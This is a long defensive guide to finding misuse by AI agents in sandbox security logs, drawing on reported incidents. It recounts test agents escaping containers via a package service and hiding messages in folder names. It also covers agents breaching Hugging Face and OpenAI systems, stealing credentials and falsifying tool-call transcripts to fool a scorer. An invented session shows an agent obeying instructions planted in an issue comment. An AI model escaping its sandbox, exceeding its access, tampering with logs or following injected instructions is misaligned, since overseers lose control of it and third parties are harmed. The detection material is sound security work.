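How a model works through a log can matter as much as the choice of model. *Detect, Repair and Audit* (2026) tests log readers on an energy system, with 18 attack periods and 180 normal ones. A model that read each log in a single pass found 13 attacks and raised 16 false alarms. An agent that proceeded in stages, was given worked examples and had to cite evidence found 14 and raised 5. Fixed rules found 11 and raised 8. One extra attack means little in a sample this small, but the drop in false alarms is substantial. Industrial equipment is probably more predictable than a developer's workspace, so the false-alarm rate could be higher in a workspace.

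None of these experiments tested whether people could find misuse in a security timeline, so they do not measure how much misuse users would miss or how many harmless events they would report. The closest is the search test by Bindschaedler and colleagues, who planted failures in synthetic logs and looked for specific facts, such as which safety check had examined a destructive command. A text search of the plain log returned 79 entries, only one of them relevant, while a search of the structured log by field returned only the relevant entry. But the researchers wrote the queries already knowing the answers, whereas a user would first have to work out what to search for.

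## What logs revealed in real incidents

Real incidents offer some evidence on whether people find misuse in logs, which the controlled tests left open. The best-documented case dates from July 2026, when AI agents under test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The two companies and a group of outside researchers worked from different records and published separate accounts, so readers can compare what each record contributed.

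### The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face

The agents were working on ExploitGym, which tests whether an agent can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI explains in its technical report that it ran them in containers without direct internet access and switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Some of the tasks were probably impossible, since no model had ever solved 198 of the 898. Agents with such tasks looked for ways to cheat, and on 8 July some of them reached the internet. They found login tokens that Hugging Face users had exposed publicly. They used these tokens and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run commands on 41 of its production servers between 11 and 13 July.

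OpenAI let three outside researchers study the agents' behaviour at its offices for six days. Two of them, Wijk and Cotra, work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the third, Greenblatt, works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they report that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

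### The package service as a route out

The containers could reach one useful service, an internal store of software packages. It fetched packages from public registries for the agents, so the containers never had to connect to the internet directly. The agents found flaws in this service that let them fetch other things through it.

On 9 July, an agent gained root on the virtual machine around its container and tried to connect to the internet directly. OpenAI's network controls still blocked the connection, so they apparently ran outside the machine. The agent then reached the internet through the package service. A log of connections at the machine's boundary would have contained one blocked connection, followed by allowed connections to an approved internal service. The outside destinations would have appeared in the package service's log, or in the content of the requests if a proxy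 had decrypted them.

The agents also used the service to talk to one another. On 12 May, during a training run, one agent left a file with the message "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" In July, agents wrote their messages into the names of folders. According to Wijk and colleagues, they didn't need to exploit a flaw to do this, because the permissions for installing packages also let them create folders. A proxy that recorded the method and path of each request would have logged these messages word for word.

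On 12 July, an agent downloaded a private 731 MB file from a Hugging Face user's account through the package service. A record of bytes transferred would have been less helpful here, because some machine-learning packages are about the same size.

Until early July, requests in the package service's log also could not be traced to a specific workload by credential alone, because OpenAI gave many workloads the same credential for the service.

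### Warnings before the intrusion

OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI's report gives the details. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about a port sweep, in which a program checks many network ports to find services it can reach. Responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the package service to exchange messages and reach other systems. On-call staff advised that the run could continue.

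The agents' activity then overloaded the package service, which failed late on 4 July. While restoring it the next day, responders found an unauthorized administrator account and plug-ins that could run commands. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and built a replacement without the flaws they had found. OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July. Agents reached the internet through the new service at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, less than 47 hours after it came online.

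On 27 June, the records were good enough for responders to trace a network alert to a particular test and discover the message board. The mistake was letting the test continue. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet grasp how significant the messages were. A single timeline showing the internet access in May, the port sweep in June and the administrator account in July might have helped them, but someone would still have had to decide to stop the tests.

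OpenAI has since expanded a system in which a model reads other models' reasoning and actions. It claims the system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The claim is hard to assess because OpenAI made it after learning what the system needed to catch. The alert on 27 June reached people in time but did not prevent the attack. OpenAI addresses that failure more directly with a new rule, under which staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

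### How Hugging Face reconstructed the attack

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026), the company uses a language model to sort signals from its security records, and a correlation among several of these signals revealed the intrusion. The attackers had moved through its systems over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that this had not always happened before.

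The fullest record of the attack came from a sandbox that a customer had rented from Modal, a cloud company. The agents had taken over the sandbox and used it as a base. While Hugging Face was stopping the intrusion, it retrieved some of the agents' logs from there. It then matched the entries with logs from its own servers.

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), published on 27 July, reconstructs the intrusion. Its summary, reproduced in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), lists about 17,600 actions in about 6,280 clusters from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July, an average of about 160 actions an hour. Hugging Face's animated replay, *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, gives the exact total as 17,613 and shows activity peaking on the third day, 11 July. The message traffic that Wijk and colleagues studied at OpenAI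 peaked on the same day. The two groups used separate sources, so the agreement makes both reconstructions more credible.

Hugging Face was lucky to get these logs, because the agents had root in the rented sandbox and could have deleted or altered them. Comparing the logs with the company's own records helps detect altered entries, but only for actions that affected its systems. The total includes only the actions that Hugging Face could recover.

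Hugging Face used language models to analyze the logs and estimates that they did in hours what would usually take days. It first tried commercial models, but their providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. Anyone planning to use a model to investigate a security timeline should first test it on realistic attack records.

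The logs gave little indication of who was behind the attack or why. On 16 July, Hugging Face still did not know which model had powered the agents. By 27 July it knew they were OpenAI's and believed they had been trying to steal the solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that the main aim was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Many agents were already confident that their tasks had no solution to steal. A list of commands could support either explanation, so investigators need the transcript to choose between them.

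### How OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible

On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were the intruders.

The alert that led to the answer concerned a different activity. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool detected unusual calls to an identity system from accounts belonging to the package service. Agents were breaking into OpenAI's own infrastructure, and they went further while responders investigated. At 14:43, they used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors. At 15:59, they gained root on a server outside their container. Responders began to stop the tests at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert.

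The stolen sensor credentials might have let the agents interfere with the monitoring, so operators should keep copies of logs where those credentials give no access.

On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored in an outside account. They warned Hugging Face, which said it had already replaced two of these credentials during its own response. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this his favourite detail of the story. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the host name of OpenAI's package service and the same outside account. OpenAI made its role public on 21 July.

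The attribution took nine days from the first theft of Hugging Face's secrets and depended on two companies comparing credentials. If a proxy had recorded a keyed fingerprint of every unfamiliar credential it could read in the agents' requests, OpenAI could have searched its log for Hugging Face's stolen tokens on 17 July.

### Altered transcripts

Wijk and colleagues found that in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents (about 7%), the agent had falsified part of the record of its tool calls. The agents had escaped from their containers and replaced part of the system that executes commands, so the transcript could show one command while the machine ran another. In one trial, an agent appeared to run a command that should have printed `REAL`, but the recorded output was `SPOOFTEST`.

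The researchers found only small trials like this one, and the transcripts still showed the agents preparing the deception. They could not rule out larger trials, which would have been harder to detect. The agents wrote in their reasoning about fooling the automatic scorer, which they expected to read the transcripts, but OpenAI had set up no such check.

OpenAI's report seems to contradict the researchers' account. OpenAI acknowledges that models tried to tamper with their outputs and message logs, but says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately use. OpenAI may be referring to different logs or runs. On whether agents falsified transcripts at all, the researchers' account is more convincing because it describes the method and gives examples from the transcripts.

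Some agents also considered editing the log files inside their containers. One noted in its reasoning that these files were "Not source of truth", but other agents tried deleting files anyway in case it helped. The transcripts were a better record because OpenAI kept them outside the containers, but the outputs in them still came from a machine that the agents had compromised. A log of network connections written outside that machine would have contained the real connections, whatever the transcript showed.

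Even with the right data, the researchers found the investigation difficult. They used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided free, to read transcripts too long for people to read in full. They say the AI systems that did much of this reading were often unreliable. Their first visit was limited to two days and a smaller set of data, and they substantially revised their account after each of two later visits. Their data was also missing a small fraction of the activity.

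### What a security timeline would have added

The table compares the main records of the attack. The last column gives the information that an investigator would have needed from another source.

| Record | Who had it | What it contributed | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' transcripts | OpenAI | Tool calls and the reasoning behind them | Reliable outputs after tampering |
| Data in the package service | OpenAI | The agents' messages and shared files | A separate credential for each workload |
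| Logs from the rented sandbox | Hugging Face, after retrieving them | Most of the 17,600 reconstructed actions | Protection from agents with root |
| Server logs | Hugging Face | Effects on its systems and signs of the break-in | The identity of the agents' operator |

A security timeline at the boundary of each container would have filled some of these gaps. It could have attached a trustworthy workspace ID to every request to the package service, linking the folder names, the relayed requests and the 731 MB download to particular agents. It would also have recorded the refused connection of 9 July alongside the requests that followed it.

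The timeline would have left out much of the attack. Once the agents controlled the rented sandbox, code there could act without sending each step through OpenAI's network. Commands and results also travelled through ordinary Hugging Face datasets, which a compromised server checked every five seconds. A proxy at OpenAI might have recorded an agent's request to write to a dataset, but not what Hugging Face's server did with the contents.

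### Anthropic's tests and the Medicare portal

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed similar breaches. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model broke into three real organizations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. Mythos 5 created a malicious package for PyPI, the public registry of Python software, and the package ran on 15 systems.

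A misconfigured test is hard to detect from a boundary log. If the mistake is in the policy, the proxy will record a connection to a real company as allowed, with a valid rule and a low severity. The record looks suspicious only when someone compares the destination with the test's intended targets. Including those targets in the session record would make this comparison possible. The package is easier to catch in principle, because publishing software requires a write request and usually a credential, and few tests need to publish anything.

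In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of it in August. If a log recorded the access, no one at OpenAI acted on it for at least a month. A timeline would have shown investigators when the agent first connected, which workspace it connected from and any credential it used. They would still have needed the portal's own log to establish which personal records, if any, the agent had opened.

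### Two cases closer to ordinary users

RADICL, which sells managed security services, has described a case in which endpoint software stopped a coding agent. Endpoint software monitors a user's computer for suspicious behaviour by other programs. The evidence was in that software's records, and the delay was short because the software intervened while the agent was working. RADICL was reporting a success for the kind of protection it sells, so the case provides little evidence of how often such software misses an agent.

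If the same agent had run in a virtual machine, endpoint software on the host would have missed most of its activity, and the security timeline would have mattered more.

More than 23,000 repositories used tj-actions/changed-files, an add-on for GitHub Actions, when an attacker compromised it in March 2025. GitHub Actions runs automatic jobs, such as building and testing a program, on temporary machines that often hold valuable credentials. The setting was similar to an AI agent sandbox, though no agent was involved. The attacker changed the add-on so that it searched the machine's memory for secrets.

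StepSecurity, a company that monitors such jobs, noticed the attack on 14 March, the day it began. Its software tracks each job's usual network destinations, and it detected an outbound connection that these jobs had never made before. The destination belonged to GitHub's service for sharing snippets of text, so a policy that approved all of GitHub's addresses would have allowed the connection.

The connection fetched the attacker's code, which printed the secrets in the job's build log, where anyone can read them if the repository is public. The network record revealed the attack but not which secrets had leaked, so developers had to search their build logs to find out. A record of credential swaps would have shortened that search by listing the credentials each job had used.

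StepSecurity's software ran on the same machine as the malicious code, so it had the usual weakness of a logger inside the guest.

### Detection delays

We cannot tell from these cases how often logs fail. An incident becomes a case report only after someone notices it, so the cases exclude undiscovered misuse, and the typical delay may be longer than they suggest. Nobody has counted the sessions in which investigators checked a log and overlooked something. For example, OpenAI found during its investigation that on 26 May, in unrelated work, agents had used exposed tokens to create a repository and a web relay on Hugging Face. Without the July intrusion, this episode might never have become public.

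Most of the evidence also comes from companies describing their own failures or successes. These companies have security teams and strong reasons to investigate, while a developer working alone may have neither the time nor the logs.

The delays below have different start and end points, so they can't be used to rank the logs or the companies. Where an account gives only months, the table gives a range.

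| Case | Start | End | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| RADICL's coding agent | The agent's suspicious activity | Endpoint software stopped it | Short, according to the vendor |
| tj-actions/changed-files | Attack began, 14 March 2025 | StepSecurity noticed an unexpected connection | Less than a day |
| Hugging Face's response | First secrets taken from its servers, 11 July 2026 | Hugging Face cut off access, 13 July | About 2 days |
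| OpenAI's package service, before the intrusion | Agents gained administrator rights, 26 June | Responders found the unauthorized account, 5 July | 9 days |
| Attribution of the Hugging Face attack | First secrets taken, 11 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face compared credentials, 20 July | 9 days |
| OpenAI's rebuilt package service | Agents reached the internet, 8 July | Monitoring tool raised an alert, 19 July | 11.5 days |
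| Medicare portal | Access in June 2026 | OpenAI learned of it in August | 1 to 3 months |
| Anthropic's tests | Earliest tests involved, April 2026 | Public disclosure, 30 July | 3 to 4 months |

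## How a user finds misuse in the timeline

In several of these incidents, logs contained signs of trouble days before anyone acted on them. Such signs are easy to miss because most look ordinary on their own. The invented session below shows how a user can read them together.

### An invented session

Maria, a developer, asks an agent to correct the installation guide in the repository `acme/site` and push the result to GitHub. Issue 88 there describes the error. In a comment on the issue, a stranger has told AI agents to register with `build-check.example` and back up the whole project to `acme/demo`, a public repository of examples. The agent follows both Maria's instructions and the stranger's.

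| No. | Time | Record |
|---|---|---|
| 501 | 09:30:00 | Session starts under policy version 12; the proxy is the only route out |
| 502 | 09:31:10 | `npm` sends 212 GET requests to `registry.npmjs.org` and receives 64 MB |
| 503 | 09:34:02 | `gh` reads issue 88 of `acme/site`; the proxy inserts `github-work` |
| 504 | 09:34:40 | Proxy refuses a request from `curl` to `build-check.example`: no matching rule; placeholder `ph-17` in the `Authorization` header |
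| 505 | 09:36:05 | Proxy refuses a push from `git` to `acme/site`: the rule allows only reading |
| 506 | 09:36:30 | Agent proposes a rule that allows pushes to `/acme/**`, with the explanation "Push the corrected guide" |
| 507 | 09:36:41 | `maria` approves the rule; policy version 13 loads |
| 508 | 09:36:44 | `git` pushes 6 kB to `acme/site`; the proxy inserts `github-work`; status 200 |
| 511 | 09:40:00 | Heartbeat; two records dropped so far |
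| 512 | 09:41:52 | `git` pushes 18 MB to `acme/demo`; the proxy inserts `github-work`; status 200 |
| 513 | 09:43:20 | `npm` sends three GET requests to `registry.npmjs.org` and receives 1 MB |
| 514 | 09:45:00 | Session ends; final number 514; two records dropped in total |

To keep the table short, some entries combine records that a real timeline would keep separate, such as a connection and its credential swap.

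### What each record proves

The opening record (501) proves which policy applied and that the proxy was running. It does not contain Maria's request to the agent, so anyone but Maria could not tell from the timeline which later actions the task needed. The package downloads (502 and 513) prove that `npm` received 65 MB from an approved registry. They look like ordinary installations, but one of the packages could be malicious.

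Record 503 proves that a program in the guest read issue 88 with Maria's credential. The misleading comment was in GitHub's response, which the timeline does not store. Reading the issue was part of the task, so a user has no reason to suspect this record until something else looks wrong.

The refused request to `build-check.example` (504) is the first strong evidence. The proxy in this invented example decrypts and searches a request before refusing it, so the record proves that a program tried to send the GitHub placeholder to a host unrelated to GitHub and that the proxy stopped it. The timing suggests that issue 88 caused the request, because the agent had read it 38 seconds earlier. But a package installed three minutes before could also have sent it, and only the transcript or a log from inside the guest could show which was responsible.

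The refused push (505) is weak evidence of misuse, because Maria had asked for a push and the policy did not yet allow one. NVIDIA's *Grant GitHub Push Access to a Sandboxed Agent* shows how to handle this situation. The default policy refuses Claude Code's push, and the developer finds the cause in the logs and then allows pushes to one repository.

The proposal (506) proves that the agent, just after being refused a push to one repository, asked for a rule covering every repository under `acme`. The wider request could be due to carelessness. The approval (507) proves that Maria's account accepted the rule 11 seconds later. She may have read only the explanation, which was true but incomplete.

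The destination and size of the push to `acme/site` (508) fit the task. Status 200 proves that GitHub answered, but not that it accepted the push, because Git reports a rejected push inside the response body. The repository's history would show whether the change arrived.

The push to `acme/demo` (512) was 3,000 times as large and went to a repository that the task did not involve. The record proves that the guest sent 18 MB there with Maria's credential, under the rule she had approved five minutes earlier. It does not show which files were in the push. On its own, the record might mean only that Maria had asked for new examples and forgotten. Together with the misplaced placeholder, it is enough reason to stop the workspace and read the transcript.

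Records 509 and 510 are missing. The heartbeat's count matches the gap, so the logger dropped them, perhaps because the disk was briefly busy. They could be harmless, or one of them could have recorded another push. The final number in record 514 shows that nothing is missing from the end.

A user who searched only for serious events would have missed the upload. NVIDIA's OpenShell logs denied connections at medium severity and allowed ones at the lowest severity, so a search for medium and above would return the two refused connections but neither of the pushes.

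### Seven checks

The same reading works for longer logs if the user, or a script, checks for a few patterns.

| Check | In Maria's session | Common innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| First contact with a destination | `build-check.example` | A new dependency or documentation site |
| Burst of denials | None | An agent repeating a failed command |
| Placeholder sent to the wrong host | `ph-17` in a request to `build-check.example` | A client with the wrong server address |
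| Credential used for a new method or repository | Pushes to `acme/site` and `acme/demo` | A new task |
| Traffic that follows a broadened approval | Push to `acme/demo` | A task that involves several repositories |
| Unusual volume | 18 MB push | Images, or the first push of a large project |
| Gap in sequence | Records 509 and 510 | An overloaded logger |

The list of known destinations should belong to the project, not the workspace, because every destination is new in a new workspace. A first connection to a host matters most where the network policy is loose. In Deno's sandboxes, for example, outbound requests can go anywhere if the developer leaves out the `allowNet` setting, so a connection to an unfamiliar host would not produce a denial.

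In a burst of denials, the number of different destinations is more informative than the total number of denials. Twenty refusals for one package server usually mean that an allow rule is missing, while refusals for twenty different hosts within a minute suggest that a program is trying to find a host that the sandbox lets it reach.

A user can't tell from the HTTP method alone whether Git is sending or receiving files, because Git uses POST requests for both. The end of the path shows the difference, though the names are confusing. A request ending in `git-upload-pack` downloads from the server, while one ending in `git-receive-pack` is a push. A check for new uses of a credential should therefore compare both the repository and the end of the path. Reading the path requires decrypting the traffic. The firewall described in Vercel's *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*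 does this only for domains where a policy has to inspect or change requests.

A script can check broadened approvals exactly. The consent record links the approved rule to the refused request, so the script can list each later request that the new rule permitted but a rule for the original repository would have refused. In Maria's session, the script would list only the push to `acme/demo`.

Users should add up volume by day, destination and credential, because a workload that split the 18 MB into 3,000 pushes of 6 kB would stay under a limit on single requests. OpenShell's published connection records have no byte counts, so its users cannot run this check on them.

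### Traffic at a package proxy

GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026), written after OpenAI's agents escaped through their package service, points out that the normal traffic of such a service, also called a package proxy, is monotonous. Connections are short, downloads are small and most requests succeed. GitLab suggests alerts for four departures from this pattern:

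- connections that stay open
- large amounts of data moving outward
- a run of requests for packages that do not exist
- any call to an administrative route

Calls to the administrative routes should trigger the strictest alert, because a program that installs packages has no reason to make them. According to GitLab, one of OpenAI's agents edited its read-only token to claim administrator rights and sent it to the route that renews tokens. The service did not check the token's signature and returned a valid administrator token. GitLab recommends blocking such routes and restricting the package proxy itself to the registries it serves.

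The other alerts will need adjusting for coding agents. Language models sometimes invent package names, so a few requests for missing packages are normal. Large downloads are a poor signal for teams that install machine-learning packages. Large uploads are a better signal, since installing a package sends out very little data.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a workspace makes 20,000 connections a day, and one of them is harmful. A check flags every harmful connection and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others. That produces about 100 false alarms (19,999 × 0.005) and one true alarm, so a user who opens an alarm at random has about a 1% chance of finding the harmful connection.

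Bayes' theorem gives the same result for any set of rates. If H means that a connection is harmful and A means that the check raises an alarm, then:

P(H | A) = P(H) × P(A | H) ÷ [P(H) × P(A | H) + P(not H) × P(A | not H)]

Here P(H) is 1 in 20,000, or 0.00005. P(A | H) is 1, because the check never misses, and P(A | not H) is 0.005. P(H | A) is therefore 0.00005 ÷ 0.00505, or about 0.0099. People tend to guess a much higher figure because they overlook how rare the harmful event is, an error called the base-rate fallacy.

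*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applied this calculation to a small computer network with two intrusions among 100,000 events a day. At 100 false alarms a day, only about 2% of alarms would be true. For two-thirds to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 1 in 100,000, even if the detector caught every intrusion. If it caught only 70% of intrusions at that rate, 58% of alarms would still be true. Reducing false alarms therefore helps much more than catching a few more intrusions.

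Axelsson expected people to ignore a detector whose alarms were mostly false. He had no experiments from computer security, so he relied on studies of operators in places such as power stations. False alarms are still a problem. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, cites measurements from one large operation where about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to real attacks.

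A placeholder sent to the wrong host is a much rarer signal. The comparison below covers 100 days with one harmful connection a day. It assumes that 30% of harmful connections contain a misplaced placeholder and that configuration mistakes cause the same signal in one of every million harmless connections.

| | Broad check | Misplaced placeholder |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms | 100 | 30 |
| False alarms | About 10,000 | 2 |
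| Share of alarms that are true | 1% | 94% |
| Harmful connections missed | 0 | 70 |

A typical developer probably has far fewer than one harmful connection a day. If there were only one in the whole 100 days, the broad check would still raise about 10,000 false alarms. The placeholder check would raise two false alarms and have a 30% chance of catching the harmful connection. Most of its alarms would also be false, but a user can easily investigate two or three alarms in 100 days.

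The assumed rate of one in a million is more plausible for random placeholders, such as those in Earendil Works' sandbox library, than for microsandbox's readable ones.

Broad checks are still useful in combination. If two independent checks each wrongly flag 0.5% of connections, both will flag a harmless connection only about once every two days. Real checks are not independent, because a new task can bring a new destination, a new repository and a large upload at once, so this would happen more often. Even so, connections that trigger several checks are the best to examine first.

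### Queries over JSON records

A user can run some of these checks on OpenShell's JSON records with a few short commands. OpenShell only records events in JSON after the user turns on the setting `ocsf_json_enabled`, so earlier events are missing from these records. The examples use `jq`, a common program for searching JSON, and assume the user has copied the files to the current folder.

The following commands list destinations that are absent from `known.txt`, a sorted list of hosts from earlier sessions:

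```
jq -r 'select(.class_uid == 4001) | .dst_endpoint.domain // empty' \
  openshell-ocsf.*.jsonl | sort -u > today.txt
comm -13 known.txt today.txt
```

This command counts refused connections by program, destination and reason, with the most frequent at the top:

```
jq -r 'select(.class_uid == 4001 and .action == "Denied")
  | [.actor.process.name, .dst_endpoint.domain, .status_detail]
  | @tsv' openshell-ocsf.*.jsonl | sort | uniq -c | sort -rn
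```

NVIDIA suggests a broader filter, `select(.action == "Denied")`, which also finds refused web requests. It is more reliable than filtering by disposition, because a refusal can have the disposition `Blocked` or `Rejected`. But it can return several records for one request, so it is less suited to counting refusals.

OpenShell has no running number for the whole workspace. For a timeline that stores one in a field called `seq`, this command finds the gaps:

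```
jq -s -c 'map(.seq) | sort | [.[:-1], .[1:]] | transpose
  | map(select(.[1] - .[0] > 1))' timeline.jsonl
```

For Maria's session it would print `[[508,511]]`, the numbers on either side of the missing records.

### Reviewing alone or as a team

A developer working alone has the advantage of knowing what the agent was supposed to do. Maria would immediately recognize the push to `acme/demo` as strange, while a colleague might have to ask her about it. The best time for a review is at the end of a session, before she forgets the details. In a few minutes, she can check what she approved, which destinations were new, where the agent sent data with her credentials, and whether any records are missing.

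OpenShell's users can do part of this from the command line. The command `openshell logs` with the option `--since 10m` shows the last ten minutes of logs, and NVIDIA publishes search patterns for the short log format, such as `OCSF CONFIG:` for policy changes. The host should notify the developer of a misplaced placeholder at once, without waiting for the review, and perhaps suspend the workspace. About once a week, the developer can go through the standing rules and delete those that no current task needs.

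A security team usually sends the logs to a SIEM, a central system that stores and searches records from many computers. NVIDIA lists several that can accept OpenShell's records, including Splunk, Elastic and Amazon Security Lake, whose native format is OCSF. OpenShell prints each event to its console in both a short and a full format, so the collector should select only lines marked `OCSF-JSON` or it will store each event twice. Each installation also needs its own gateway name, because records from gateways that share the default name appear to come from the same place.

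Unlike a single developer, the team can compare workspaces. If twelve agents contact the same unfamiliar host on the same morning, they may have installed the same bad package or read the same poisoned page. But with 200 developers, the broad check described above would raise about 20,000 false alarms a day.

The team should therefore investigate only the most specific signals itself, such as misplaced placeholders, unexplained gaps and attempts by one sandbox to use another's credential. For the rest, it can ask the developer concerned a short question, such as "Did you ask the agent to push to `acme/demo`?" Grouping these signals first helps, because a hundred connections to one new package server need only one answer.

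### Responding to suspected misuse

Once Maria suspects misuse, she should stop the workspace, preserve the log, revoke and replace credentials, check GitHub's log and narrow the policy, in that order.

She should stop the guest first because the proxy will keep inserting her credential as long as the guest runs. In the managed workspaces NVIDIA describes, a kill switch stops the virtual machine and ends the user's login session. If the product can suspend the guest or cut off its network, that is often better than shutting it down, because the guest's memory may contain evidence.

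Some products delete their logs when the workspace stops, so the user may have to save them first. For OpenShell on Docker or Kubernetes, the quickest way is to save the supervisor's console output with `docker logs` or `kubectl logs`. On Podman, `podman cp` can copy the log files while the supervisor is running, according to NVIDIA. When OpenShell runs the workload in a virtual machine, the supervisor's files stay on the host. If an upload is still in progress, Maria should stop the workspace at once, even if that deletes the logs. She should not delete the sandbox yet, because that would also erase the gateway's copy of recent log lines.

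She should also save the transcript and a copy of the guest's disk, and record the timeline's latest hash somewhere else. She should check the shared project folder for new scripts before she runs Git or opens the project in an editor that executes code from it.

The timeline helps her decide which credentials to revoke. The proxy inserted `github-work` only in requests to GitHub, and the placeholder bound for `build-check.example` never left the host. The token is probably safe, though she can replace it in a few minutes. The 18 MB push is more urgent. If it contained the whole project, every password and key in the project's files is now public. The proxy never protected those because the guest held the real values.

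Before she deletes the old token, Maria should calculate its SHA-256 hash, which she will need to search GitHub's enterprise log for other uses.

Unlike the timeline, GitHub's records can show whether GitHub accepted the push to `acme/demo`, whether either record missing from the timeline was another push, and whether anyone used the token from an unfamiliar address. The user should remove the uploaded files from the repository's history as well as its current version, because deleting them in a new commit leaves the old version in the history. She still has to assume that someone copied them.

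Finally, she can replace the rule for `/acme/**` with one that allows pushes only to `acme/site`. She also has to delete the comment on issue 88, or the next agent to read the issue will find the same instructions.

### Misuse that looks permitted

A more careful attacker could avoid all seven checks. Suppose the comment had asked the agent to add a "working example" of the configuration to the installation guide, and the agent had copied a real database password from a settings file. The agent would still have pushed to the right repository, `acme/site`, with the right credential and under an approved rule, and the push would have been perhaps 100 bytes larger. If `acme/site` is public, anyone could then read the password, but the timeline would look the same as after an honest correction.

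Formal's *Sandboxing agentic coding tools is a networking problem* points out that a single domain can offer many different actions, and that attackers have used broad lists of approved domains to extract data. Rules about methods and paths limit which of those actions are allowed, but they cannot help here because the harmful push and the one the user asked for are the same request.

Other records could reveal the password:

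| Record | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Repository's history | The password in the changed file |
| Agent's transcript | The comment, and the agent's decision to copy the settings |
| Log inside the guest | A program opening the settings file |
| GitHub's audit log | A push by Maria's account, with nothing unusual about it |

A log of the agent's tool calls may help if the agent works through tools rather than the shell. Databricks' *Tutorial* on controlling a coding agent's access to GitHub sets up a gateway that blocks write operations and logs every tool call. An agent that ran `git push` in a terminal would bypass the gateway, so the log would not include the push.

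The repository's history is the easiest of these records to check, because developers already know how to read a list of changed lines. Maria could have found the password before it became public if the policy had let the agent push only to a private branch and left publishing to her. Once the password was public, the timeline would still give the time of the push, which is the earliest a stranger could have used the password.
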